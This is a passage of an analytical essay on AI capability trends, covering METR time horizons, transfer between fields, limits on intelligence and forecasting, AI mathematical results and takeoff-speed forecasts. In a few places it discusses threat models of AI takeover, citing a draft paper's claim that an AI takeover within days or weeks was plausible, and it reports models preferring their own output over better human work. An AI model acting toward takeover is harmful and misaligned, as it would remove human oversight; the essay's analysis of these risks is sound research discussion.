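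Developers can also train specialist models and combine them into one. According to its 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2, the Chinese company DeepSeek made several copies of one pretrained model and trained each with reinforcement learning in a different area, such as mathematics, programming or web search. DeepSeek then used these specialists to generate training examples for a single general model. The general model was slightly worse than each specialist in that specialist's area, but further reinforcement learning closed most of the gap. Other developers average the specialists' weights, which can work if the specialists all started from the same pretrained model.

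Merging specialist models could produce broad competence quickly even if training in one field doesn't improve performance in others. Suppose a specialist takes two months to train. Training twenty one after another would take more than three years, but a developer with enough chips could train them all at once in two months and then combine them. Each specialist would still need its own practice tasks and a way to mark the answers, and for many fields nobody has either.

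### Does training in one field help in another?

Models that do well in one field tend to do well in others, as would be expected if one general ability lay behind many skills. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared dozens of models on standard benchmarks and found that a single number per model accounted for roughly 80 percent of the variation in their scores.

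The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Anthropic adapted for its own models, relies on the same pattern. It gives each model an ability θ (theta) and each benchmark a difficulty *b* and a slope *a*. It chooses them so that the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

fits the real results as closely as possible. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent, and a large *a* means that scores rise steeply around that point. Because each model gets only one θ, the formula can fit well only if scores in different fields rise together.

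The index can also be calculated from one field's benchmarks alone. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 overall but 167 in software engineering. The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. At that rate, the six-point gap between Astra's two fields equals about four months of progress. Work in mathematics and programming is easy to check, however, so this small gap is weak evidence of how Astra would do in law or management.

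Rising scores in many fields don't prove transfer, meaning that skill in one field helps in another. Each new generation of models usually has more compute and better data for every field, so its scores would rise in all of them even without transfer. Similarly, if a school lengthened every lesson, its pupils' history and chemistry marks would both improve, even if studying one subject didn't help with the other.

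A better test is to train a model in one field and examine it in another. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They looked at more than 20 openly available reasoning models and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics had not improved much in other fields. They also trained copies of one model with 14 billion weights on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, while those trained to imitate written solutions often lost general abilities.

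Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's internal workings much more than reinforcement learning did. This makes sense, since imitation pulls a model toward someone else's way of writing, while reinforcement learning strengthens what the model already does. So whether learning mathematics helps a model in other fields seems to depend heavily on how it learns. But the experiment used one fairly small model, and most of the other tests, such as science questions and coding, had definite answers, as mathematics does.

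Even this limited transfer compares well with transfer in humans. Adults who train their working memory or play chess seem to gain almost nothing in unrelated skills once researchers control for placebo effects. However, the comparison overstates the model's advantage, because science questions often involve a lot of mathematics.

### Time horizons

A benchmark score of 60 percent in law and one of 60 percent in programming may describe very different levels of ability. The time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced at METR, instead measures tasks by how long they take people. METR pays skilled professionals to do a task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

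probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the model's time horizon. The model's 80 percent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time, is shorter, at *h* × 4^(−1/β). If β were 1, a model with a time horizon of 20 hours would have an 80 percent horizon of five hours.

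The horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long a model can work on its own. Models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5's ability, for example, was very uneven even within software. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

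In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had just enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228 and roughly doubled the number that take people eight hours or more, to 31, but that was still too few because Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 hours or to 20.

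METR then added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizons of public models are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. In March 2025 the leading horizon was about an hour. Lee calculates that measuring human performance on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 per person, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. Most of the human times in the new set are therefore estimates, as Faisal notes.

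Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes those human times mainly because METR had only about three successful attempts per task, recruited people mostly through its staff's professional networks, and paid them by the hour. The people it timed were also new to the projects. When METR compared them with its own engineers on issues from its own code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. A "five-hour task" may therefore take someone who knows the code an hour or less.

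Errors in the human times affect the level of the horizons much more than their growth, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that nobody can learn anything meaningful from the graph. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the human times treated as uncertain. Systematic errors as large as the usual differences between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation tested changed the doubling time by even 10 percent. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used stronger people on the longer tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

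Tasks that take humans longer also aren't always much harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for the systems. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a small improvement, while the next tenfold increase takes a much larger one. The rise from GPT-4 to o1 was almost entirely within this range. The later rise from 40 minutes to many hours was above it, so the recent growth is, if anything, more impressive than the raw figures suggest.

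These tasks are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In July 2025 METR published *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which applied the measure to other benchmarks. Horizons for mathematics contests, science questions and competitive programming were about 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

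### Work that is easy to check

In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each predicted later models' results. Progress had clearly accelerated on the overall capabilities index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines fitted best, with reasoning models starting higher than other models and improving two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the data can't show whether progress jumped to a faster steady rate or is still speeding up.

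The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, giving them five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't used reinforcement learning to prepare models for such restricted conditions. The measure also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real change. Still, if faster progress on other coding tasks didn't carry over to WeirdML, which is also a coding test, it might not carry over to history or management either. The three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers and developers have trained their models hardest.

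Models have done worse on messier software tasks from the beginning. Kwa and colleagues (2025) scored tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources, a changing environment or mistakes that can't be undone. Witkin points out that no model at the time succeeded at more than 30 percent of the messier half. Code can also pass every test and still be something no maintainer would want to keep, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests mark it.

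METR's November update therefore included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) cites an MIT Technology Review report that the staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. However, METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". There are too few tasks of this kind to calculate a doubling time for judgment.

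In an earlier test in June 2026, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a separate, open-ended research task, however, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Such mistakes can make research worthless even if the researcher does every later step perfectly.

Companies' own records show a similar gap. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their models succeed at tasks that employees give them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compares those data with projections based on METR's chart. He calculates that the projected 80 percent horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google.

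Part of this gap may come from measuring human time differently, since METR's contractors didn't know the projects the way employees know their own. If OpenAI and Google estimated how long each task would take an experienced employee, METR's factor of 5 to 18 would account for most of the difference and leave a factor of about two to eight.

Impossible or badly described tasks would also shorten the internal horizons. In an extreme example from METR (2026), every model's 99 percent horizon comes out as zero if 2 percent of a benchmark's tasks are broken. The 80 percent horizon is less affected, but if β is 1 and 15 percent of the tasks that employees assign can't be done as described, it still falls to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. A company's real work probably contains many more such tasks than a carefully built test does.

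### Results across fields in 2026

General-purpose models have nevertheless done very well in several fields besides mathematics and ordinary programming. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) compared the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both had to ask questions and order tests. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models could break into its hardest simulated company network.

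Models look less capable in two tests from November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) collects 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had gotten wrong.

| Task | AI result | Comparison |
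|---|---|---|
| Physics calculations | 49 of 50 correct | A typical problem takes a world expert up to about a day |
| Very hard diagnoses | 83% correct | Physicians with reference materials: 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% correct | Physicians: 47% |
| Breaking into the network | Success in every completed run by two OpenAI models | An earlier OpenAI model never succeeded |
| Epoch AI's own work | GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, Claude Fable 5.2 82% | No model met the standard on any task |
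| Easy questions, one try | 96 to 98% for the five best models | Questions chosen to be easy for people |
| The same questions, right every time | 86% on average for those five | |

Each of the tasks where AI did best has a definite answer. A calculation is right or wrong, an intruder gets in or stays out, and the simulated medical cases use past patients whose final diagnosis is on record. This removes a difficulty of real medicine, where doctors often have to act without ever learning whether they were right.

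The models' failures at Epoch AI resemble those METR saw. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would make it hard for them to improve by grading themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's capabilities index but were 17 points apart here, so a general index can miss differences that matter a great deal in actual work.

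In Humanity's First Exam, a test of easy questions, mistakes in seeing the pictures accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. A model's score also fell from about 97 percent to 86 percent when it had to answer every repetition and close variant of a question correctly. That inconsistency matters for practical work. If a job has 20 steps and a worker gets each one right 97 percent of the time, the whole job goes right only 54 percent of the time, unless someone catches the errors.

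Different models also lead in different fields. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested leading models in 11 commercially valuable fields. Claude Opus 5.5 did best in chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading; Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in biology and software engineering; and GPT-6 Astra in materials science and self-improvement tasks. Almost every model scored zero in finance and law. The best overall score was 12 percent, but this is a poor measure of how capable the models are, because the benchmark targets tasks that current models rarely solve. The differences between fields are more informative, although they don't reflect ability alone, because safety filters lowered some models' scores in biology, cybersecurity and alignment.

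### Does unevenness block broad competence or only delay it?

If weak fields improve as fast as strong ones, they will later reach the strong ones' current level. METR's 2025 comparison supports this for computer use. A horizon that is 40 to 100 times shorter is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind. That is a lag of three to four years at seven months per doubling, and about two years or slightly less at the current 3.6 months. Self-driving improves at only 0.6 doublings a year, so its gap would keep growing.

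Data from real work also fit poorly with a fixed delay. Faisal reports Naam's finding that the gap between the forecasts and the companies' internal horizons has roughly tripled since June 2026. Horizons on real tasks are growing, but much more slowly than projected. Employees may have given the models vaguer and harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress. Outsiders can't tell how much is hidden without a fixed set of real tasks to test each new model on.

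Some people who doubt that AI will quickly become competent in many fields regard fields where a computer can check the answers as a special case. Reinforcement learning depends on quick feedback, but judging a legal strategy or a research plan takes an expert's time or has to wait years for the outcome. Commenting on METR's update in Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. On this view, automated AI research would make models steadily better at tasks a computer can grade, but they would improve slowly at other tasks.

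The results on WeirdML, on METR's judgment tasks and at Epoch AI all fit this view. But developers can make more kinds of work checkable. Microsoft's diagnostic test used past cases with known outcomes, hid the outcomes and marked the answers against them. Developers could do something similar with engineering failures, completed drug trials or old forecasts. This works less well where the outcome depends on the decision itself, because nobody knows, for example, how a company would have done under a strategy it rejected.

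The opposing view is that skill in AI research would lead to competence in the other fields. Learning from few examples, from experience on the job and from work that nobody can grade automatically are all problems in AI research. If millions of AI researchers solved them, progress in law or management would no longer depend on people building training tasks by hand. In Cotra's simplest extrapolation, faster AI research leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Such an extrapolation holds only if the research gains spread to nearly all fields.

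*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) gives some support for the early part of that chain. It describes a loop in which a higher score on the capabilities index yields more research labor, which increases total research effort, which in turn raises the score. Recently, a moderate rise in the index brought a large increase in useful research labor, which made this part of the loop stronger than Davidson had expected. So general ability, as the index measures it, seems to help with at least one complicated real job. However, the index consists mostly of tasks with definite answers, so the loop could repeat many times without improving a model's judgment of a legal strategy.

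Finding a good way to train models on hard-to-check work is also circular, because testing whether a new method produces better work requires a judge who can already recognize better work. The models that preferred their own output at Epoch AI would be poor judges. People could judge the work instead, as METR's staff did with the evaluation designs. They might need to grade only a few hundred examples to check whether an automatic grader agrees with them, and the grader could then mark millions. This would be slow by computer standards but much faster than training a new generation of human experts. Relying on human judges would also limit the system to roughly the best human judgment in the field, unless later results showed which judgments had been right.

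Fully automating AI research requires judgment, such as choosing which experiments deserve scarce compute and noticing when a rising score doesn't reflect real improvement. AI research also includes designing evaluations, a task on which models only recently reached METR's borderline. An AI system that is good only at checkable work would therefore probably leave people as the bottleneck. This makes it less likely that an AI could be superhuman at AI research but hopeless at anything open-ended.

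If AI systems acquire good research judgment, it might still transfer poorly to other fields. Researchers learn which ideas are likely to work by seeing many experiments succeed and fail, and that experience doesn't help much in predicting how a jury will react or whether a patient will keep taking a drug. METR's two kinds of judgment task could be used to test for transfer. If a model that learned to design better evaluations also became better at grading philosophical arguments, without practice at grading them, that would be evidence that judgment can transfer.

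## How much room is there above human ability?

AI systems that became competent in many fields might still be only slightly better than the best people. Some researchers expect extra intelligence to stop being useful because the world is so hard to predict. Others see no reason why the limit should be near the human level.

### The case for a low ceiling

Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in 2016 that intelligence has a limit, much as machining can never reach perfect precision. In a passage that Sotala quotes, Lawrence reasons that good decisions depend on predictions, and that errors grow the further ahead a prediction reaches. Beyond some point the future becomes "too misty to compute any more". More computing power hardly helps, because reducing the uncertainty takes exponentially more of it. However, he tended to agree with Bostrom that the limit is far above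 human intelligence.

A chaotic system such as the weather shows the effect most clearly. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days and starts at a hundredth of the size that would make the forecast useless. The forecast is useful for about 13 days. Measurements ten times as accurate extend that to 20 days, and a hundred times as accurate to 27. If errors instead grew in proportion to time, measurements ten times as accurate would make the forecast last ten times as long. How soon extra intelligence stops helping therefore depends on how errors grow in each field.

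Lawrence (2026), in *Information, Energy and Intelligence*, compares superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Memory is finite, and there is a statistical limit to how much anyone can learn from a given set of data. Lawrence concludes from these limits that superintelligence would violate physical law.

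A superintelligence only has to be far better than people, so it doesn't need the infinite speed or perfect efficiency that these limits rule out. Lawrence's own figures leave a lot of room above human ability. A computer doing 10¹⁵ operations a second for a year would need at least about 100 joules, while a human brain uses about 600 million joules in that time. Even at Lawrence's highest estimate of the brain's computing, 10¹⁸ operations a second, the brain uses about 6,000 times the minimum. Real machines won't get close to the minimum, because they also spend energy on moving data and taking measurements. But the limit is so far away that it is no reason to expect ability to stop just above ours.

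Lawrence was more tentative two months earlier, in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026). The essay discusses Laplace's demon, an imaginary mind that can calculate the whole future because it knows every law and position in nature. Some processes may have no shortcut, so the only way to learn their result is to run every step. Lawrence asks whether this could lead to a theorem that demon-like minds are impossible, and answers "I don't know". Such a theorem would concern perfect predictors, and a mind can be much better than a human one without being perfect.

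### Why the limit may be far above us

Sotala accepts that no mind could make a single plan that allows for every possibility, but sees no reason to think people are near the limits of prediction. The biological limits on the human brain have no obvious connection to the point where more intelligence stops being useful.

The two aren't entirely independent, however. Larger brains need more food and make births more difficult, so they evolve only while the extra intelligence outweighs these disadvantages. Human brains may have stopped growing partly because the gains were shrinking, a possibility Sotala allows for. But natural selection favors intelligence only when it leads to more surviving children, and extra intelligence that barely made up for the food it required in a hunter could be very useful to a scientist. Sotala also cites Yudkowsky's point that a human brain is only about four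 times the size of a chimpanzee's, so large gains in ability don't always require exponentially more hardware.

The argument is about intelligence in general, but some tasks have a ceiling at the human level. An ordinary adult can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no superintelligence could do better.

A mind can also achieve a lot without long-range forecasts. Nobody can predict the temperature outside a month from now, but a thermostat keeps a room warm by reacting to each change. Sotala expects AI systems to benefit from reacting in this way, because they could revise their plans faster than human opponents. The best human forecasters have shown no ability to foresee shocks like the attacks of September 11, 2001, but Sotala cites Philip Tetlock's view that they can predict much of what follows.

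### Seeing 300 days ahead

Sotala's main evidence about forecasting comes from Tetlock's tournament, the Good Judgment Project, which called its best participants superforecasters. Participants gave probabilities for events such as Greece leaving the European Union by a certain date. The project graded these forecasts with Brier scores, which measure the squared difference between the probabilities and what happened, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.5.

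In the first year, superforecasters scored 0.25, about what someone would score by always giving the correct answer a probability of 65 percent. The other participants scored 0.37, which corresponds to about 57 percent. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than the others looking 100 days ahead. They had no special expertise in most of the subjects, and some spent only a few hours a day on many questions. Sotala therefore doubts that they considered vastly more possibilities than the others did. They probably could not have predicted three times as far ahead if doing so took exponentially more thought.

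But the threefold difference is less impressive than it sounds. Many political situations change slowly, so a forecast may get only a little worse with each extra month. If everyone's scores worsened by 0.06 for every 100 days, the first-year gap of 0.12 would be enough to explain the extra 200 days. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* warns that the result might not hold for other kinds of question, since information about the weather goes out of date in days and information about the climate lasts for decades. The tournament is good evidence that skill helps with forecasts several months ahead, but it doesn't show how far ahead a much better mind could predict.

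### Differences among the most talented

Sotala also considers whether extra ability stops mattering among people who already have a lot of it. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed more than 5,000 people since the 1970s. Researchers chose most of them at about age 12 using the SAT, a test for high school students. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* explains that a test this hard can separate children who would all get top marks on an easier one. Sotala gives these results:

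| Group | Earned a doctorate | Tenure at a top-50 US university | Earned a patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | About 1% | – | 1% |
| Bottom quarter of the top 1% | 20% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Top quarter of the top 1% | 32% | 3% | 7.5% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | – | – | 19% |

If ability follows a bell curve, the three talented groups average about 2.4, 3.1 and 4 standard deviations above the mean, and the share with patents rises about two and a half to three times with each standard deviation, with no sign of slowing. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* also reports no apparent threshold beyond which more ability stops mattering.

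Patents and tenure are imperfect measures of what ability achieves. According to *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria*, being better at math than at verbal tasks also predicts patents, although this difference is unrelated to general ability. Tenured jobs are limited, and a slightly better candidate may win one over the others, so small differences in work can lead to large differences in careers.

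These results may not extend to machines, because everyone in the study has a human brain, and returns that rise steadily across the human range could still level off just above it. But machines could also be better in ways that hardly vary among people. A computer simulation can include thousands of variables, while human experts typically keep track of about three. Sotala also describes software that used people's Facebook "likes" to judge their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends could.

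Sotala grew more cautious while revising the paper. In the 2016 draft, Sotala concluded that the limits of prediction place little meaningful upper bound on AI, and that a takeover within days or weeks was plausible. The revised conclusion omits both claims and is limited to a reasonable chance that AI could substantially outperform people in many fields. The evidence from human experts supports the revised version much better, since none of it measures ability beyond the human range.

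### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems can now compete directly with superforecasters on ForecastBench, which scores both on a Brier scale from 0 to 1. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, superforecasters led the best language models by 0.017 points. The models were improving by about 0.015 points a year, and the institute projected that they would catch up in November 2026.

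They may have done so sooner. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines several models' forecasts. If it were exactly as accurate as superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41 percent of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16 percent. These tests did not find a difference, but that does not establish that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate.

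The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and answered different questions from the AI systems, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison is between steadily improving AI systems and a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions reward access to data more than judgment. Several new systems also enter every two weeks, so one would eventually match the superforecasters by luck.

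Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether forecasters did better than someone who copied that price. Of the forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest. On Metaculus, another forecasting site, people may still be ahead of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated by extrapolation that the best AI systems would score about 31 in July 2026, compared with 36 for top professionals.

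The best people and the best AI systems therefore score close together, as they would if both were near the limit of what anyone can predict. Such a limit exists. If an event has a 70 percent chance given everything anyone could know, even a perfect forecaster should expect a score of 0.21 on ForecastBench's scale. But a tie in one year is weak evidence that both are near the limit, because any system that improves past the human level has to match it at some point. The case for a ceiling on this kind of forecasting would be much stronger if AI systems were still level with superforecasters after another year or two of progress.

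### What AI found in mathematics

Mathematics is a different test because a proof contains no noise, so a correct step stays correct however many steps follow it. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that on November 20 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians had failed to prove the conjecture for 167 years, so the best human work was not the limit of what is possible.

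It is harder to judge how far the result exceeds human ability. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The first version of the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, but a 76,000-line version appeared five days later, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Groups of people have written more Lean than that, so a proof may have been within human reach. The result is strong evidence against a low ceiling on mathematical reasoning, but it provides almost no evidence about forecasting.

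AI has also overturned an assumed limit in computer science. The 3SUM problem is to find out whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Standard methods take about *n*² steps for *n* numbers, and many computer scientists assumed that no method could lower the exponent. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted that assumption in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it.

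The new exponent is 1.9992. Ignoring constant factors, this saves about 1 percent of the steps for a list of a million numbers. The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the saving to reach half, so the gain is not yet useful in practice. Nobody knows how much further the exponent can fall, but it can't go below 1 because any method has to read the whole list.

For the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, researchers now know how fast the standard kind of method can be. Since 1965 engineers have used a method that takes about *n* log *n* steps. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved in November that about *n* × √(log *n*) steps are enough, and that no method can use fewer in the standard linear-circuit model, which allows only adding numbers and multiplying them by constants. The proof is in Lean, so a computer has checked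 every step.

For a million data points, log *n* is about 20 and its square root about 4.5. The best possible method of this kind is therefore only about 4.5 times as fast as the one people found in 1965, ignoring constant factors. For such methods, the limit was just above what people had achieved, and no amount of intelligence can raise it. A designer could still get around this limit by accepting an approximate answer or finding a way to avoid computing the full transform.

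### Different kinds of ceiling

Limits on intelligence itself come from logic or from how the world works. Examples are the Fourier transform bound and the unpredictability of a fair coin toss. These limits apply to particular tasks, and nobody has found a general one close to the human level.

A ceiling on intelligence per unit of hardware limits what a fixed stock of chips can do. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone would level off once programs used the chips as well as possible. Lawrence's figures imply that a brain runs on about 19 watts, while a single high-end AI chip uses several hundred. This rough comparison suggests that AI hardware and software together are still far from the limit. An owner who reaches it can also buy more chips.

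The current training method may have its own limit. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, easily beat AlphaGo, which had learned partly from them, so AlphaGo's level was not the limit of Go. Models trained to imitate human writing might similarly level off near human ability in work that nobody can check automatically. Proofs are easy to check, and so are forecasts once the events have happened, so developers can train models beyond the human level in both.

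Limited data can be the hardest limit to overcome. Suppose a drug helps half of all patients. After a trial with 100 patients, the estimate of its success rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Under the Cramér–Rao bound, one of the limits Lawrence lists, no unbiased method can be more precise with the same data. Reducing the error to half a point takes 10,000 patients. A superintelligence could design a more informative trial or draw on other evidence, but it couldn't get a more precise unbiased estimate from those 100 results alone.

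These ceilings all look the same on a chart, because scores stop rising. To tell them apart, researchers have to find what makes scores rise again. If more chips help, hardware was the limit. If a new method helps with the same chips and data, the limit was the old method. If nothing helps, scores may have reached a ceiling on intelligence itself, or researchers may not have found the right method yet, as was the case for 3SUM until October 2026.

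## How soon could broad superhuman competence follow?

Some tasks have a known limit, but the evidence does not show a general ceiling close to human ability. Forecasts of how long AI systems would take to get far above human ability range from days to decades, partly because forecasters disagree about AI and partly because they are estimating different intervals.

### Where the clock starts and stops

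Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far above human ability. Both ends are vague, so the AI Futures Project has defined milestones along the way. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that a company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds two later milestones. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work.

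Broad superhuman competence most closely matches the Top-Expert-Dominating AI milestone. The most useful point from which to measure the time to reach it is probably the Superhuman AI Researcher, because human researchers no longer limit the pace after that. A forecast that starts from the Automated Coder will give a longer time, even if its author expects the same events, because it includes the time AI needs to acquire research judgment.

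Others measure the time to different milestones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several, including when AI changes the physical world and when human decisions can no longer alter the outcome. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that a model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least in a demonstration using models less advanced than the leading ones. That could happen well before any company could do without its researchers.

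In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested calling a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year. The world economy now grows by about 3 percent a year and takes more than 20 years to double, so even a "slow" takeoff in this sense would mean faster economic growth than ever before.

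### From days to decades

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes two early positions. Hanson expected people to build on one another's inventions over decades or centuries, as they did in the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky expected hours to years, depending on the starting point. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027 (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology that will spread through the economy over decades.

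| Forecaster | What they time | Length | Main premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | From an AI that can improve itself to one far beyond people | Hours to years | A mind can rebuild itself at computer speed on hardware that already exists |
| Sotala, 2016 draft | The rise of an AI able to take over | Days or weeks not ruled out | Prediction has no ceiling near the human level |
| *AI 2027* | From automated coding to superintelligence | About a year | Each better model speeds up research on the next |
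| Forethought | More than three years of AI progress, in a software intelligence explosion | Under a year, with 60% probability | Better software speeds up software research, even with a fixed stock of chips |
| Hanson | An economy-wide revolution | Decades or centuries | Progress needs many small innovations from many people |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | The spread of AI through society | Decades | Organizations, laws and habits change slowly |

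A takeoff lasting days requires improvements that work without a new training run. As long as a large run takes three months, a few days is enough time to rewrite a scaffold but not to train a new generation of models. Sotala dropped the claim about days or weeks from the revised paper. Forecasts of months to a few years depend mainly on *r* and on how soon a shortage of compute for experiments slows research.

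The longest forecasts are mostly about how AI spreads, while the shorter ones are mostly about what it can do. Forecasts at opposite ends of the table could therefore both come true. For example, an AI could outperform every expert in 2028, and hospitals could still take until 2050 to reorganize around it.

Slow adoption would be weak evidence about takeoff if AI companies used their best systems mainly for their own research. In a discussion with Narayanan, Cotra worried that they might do this and postpone ordinary products until better AI made them much easier to build. Narayanan said his views would change substantially if AI companies were quickly giving their systems broad authority internally, such as by letting them lead teams, handle purchases and move large sums of money.

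### One system or a whole economy

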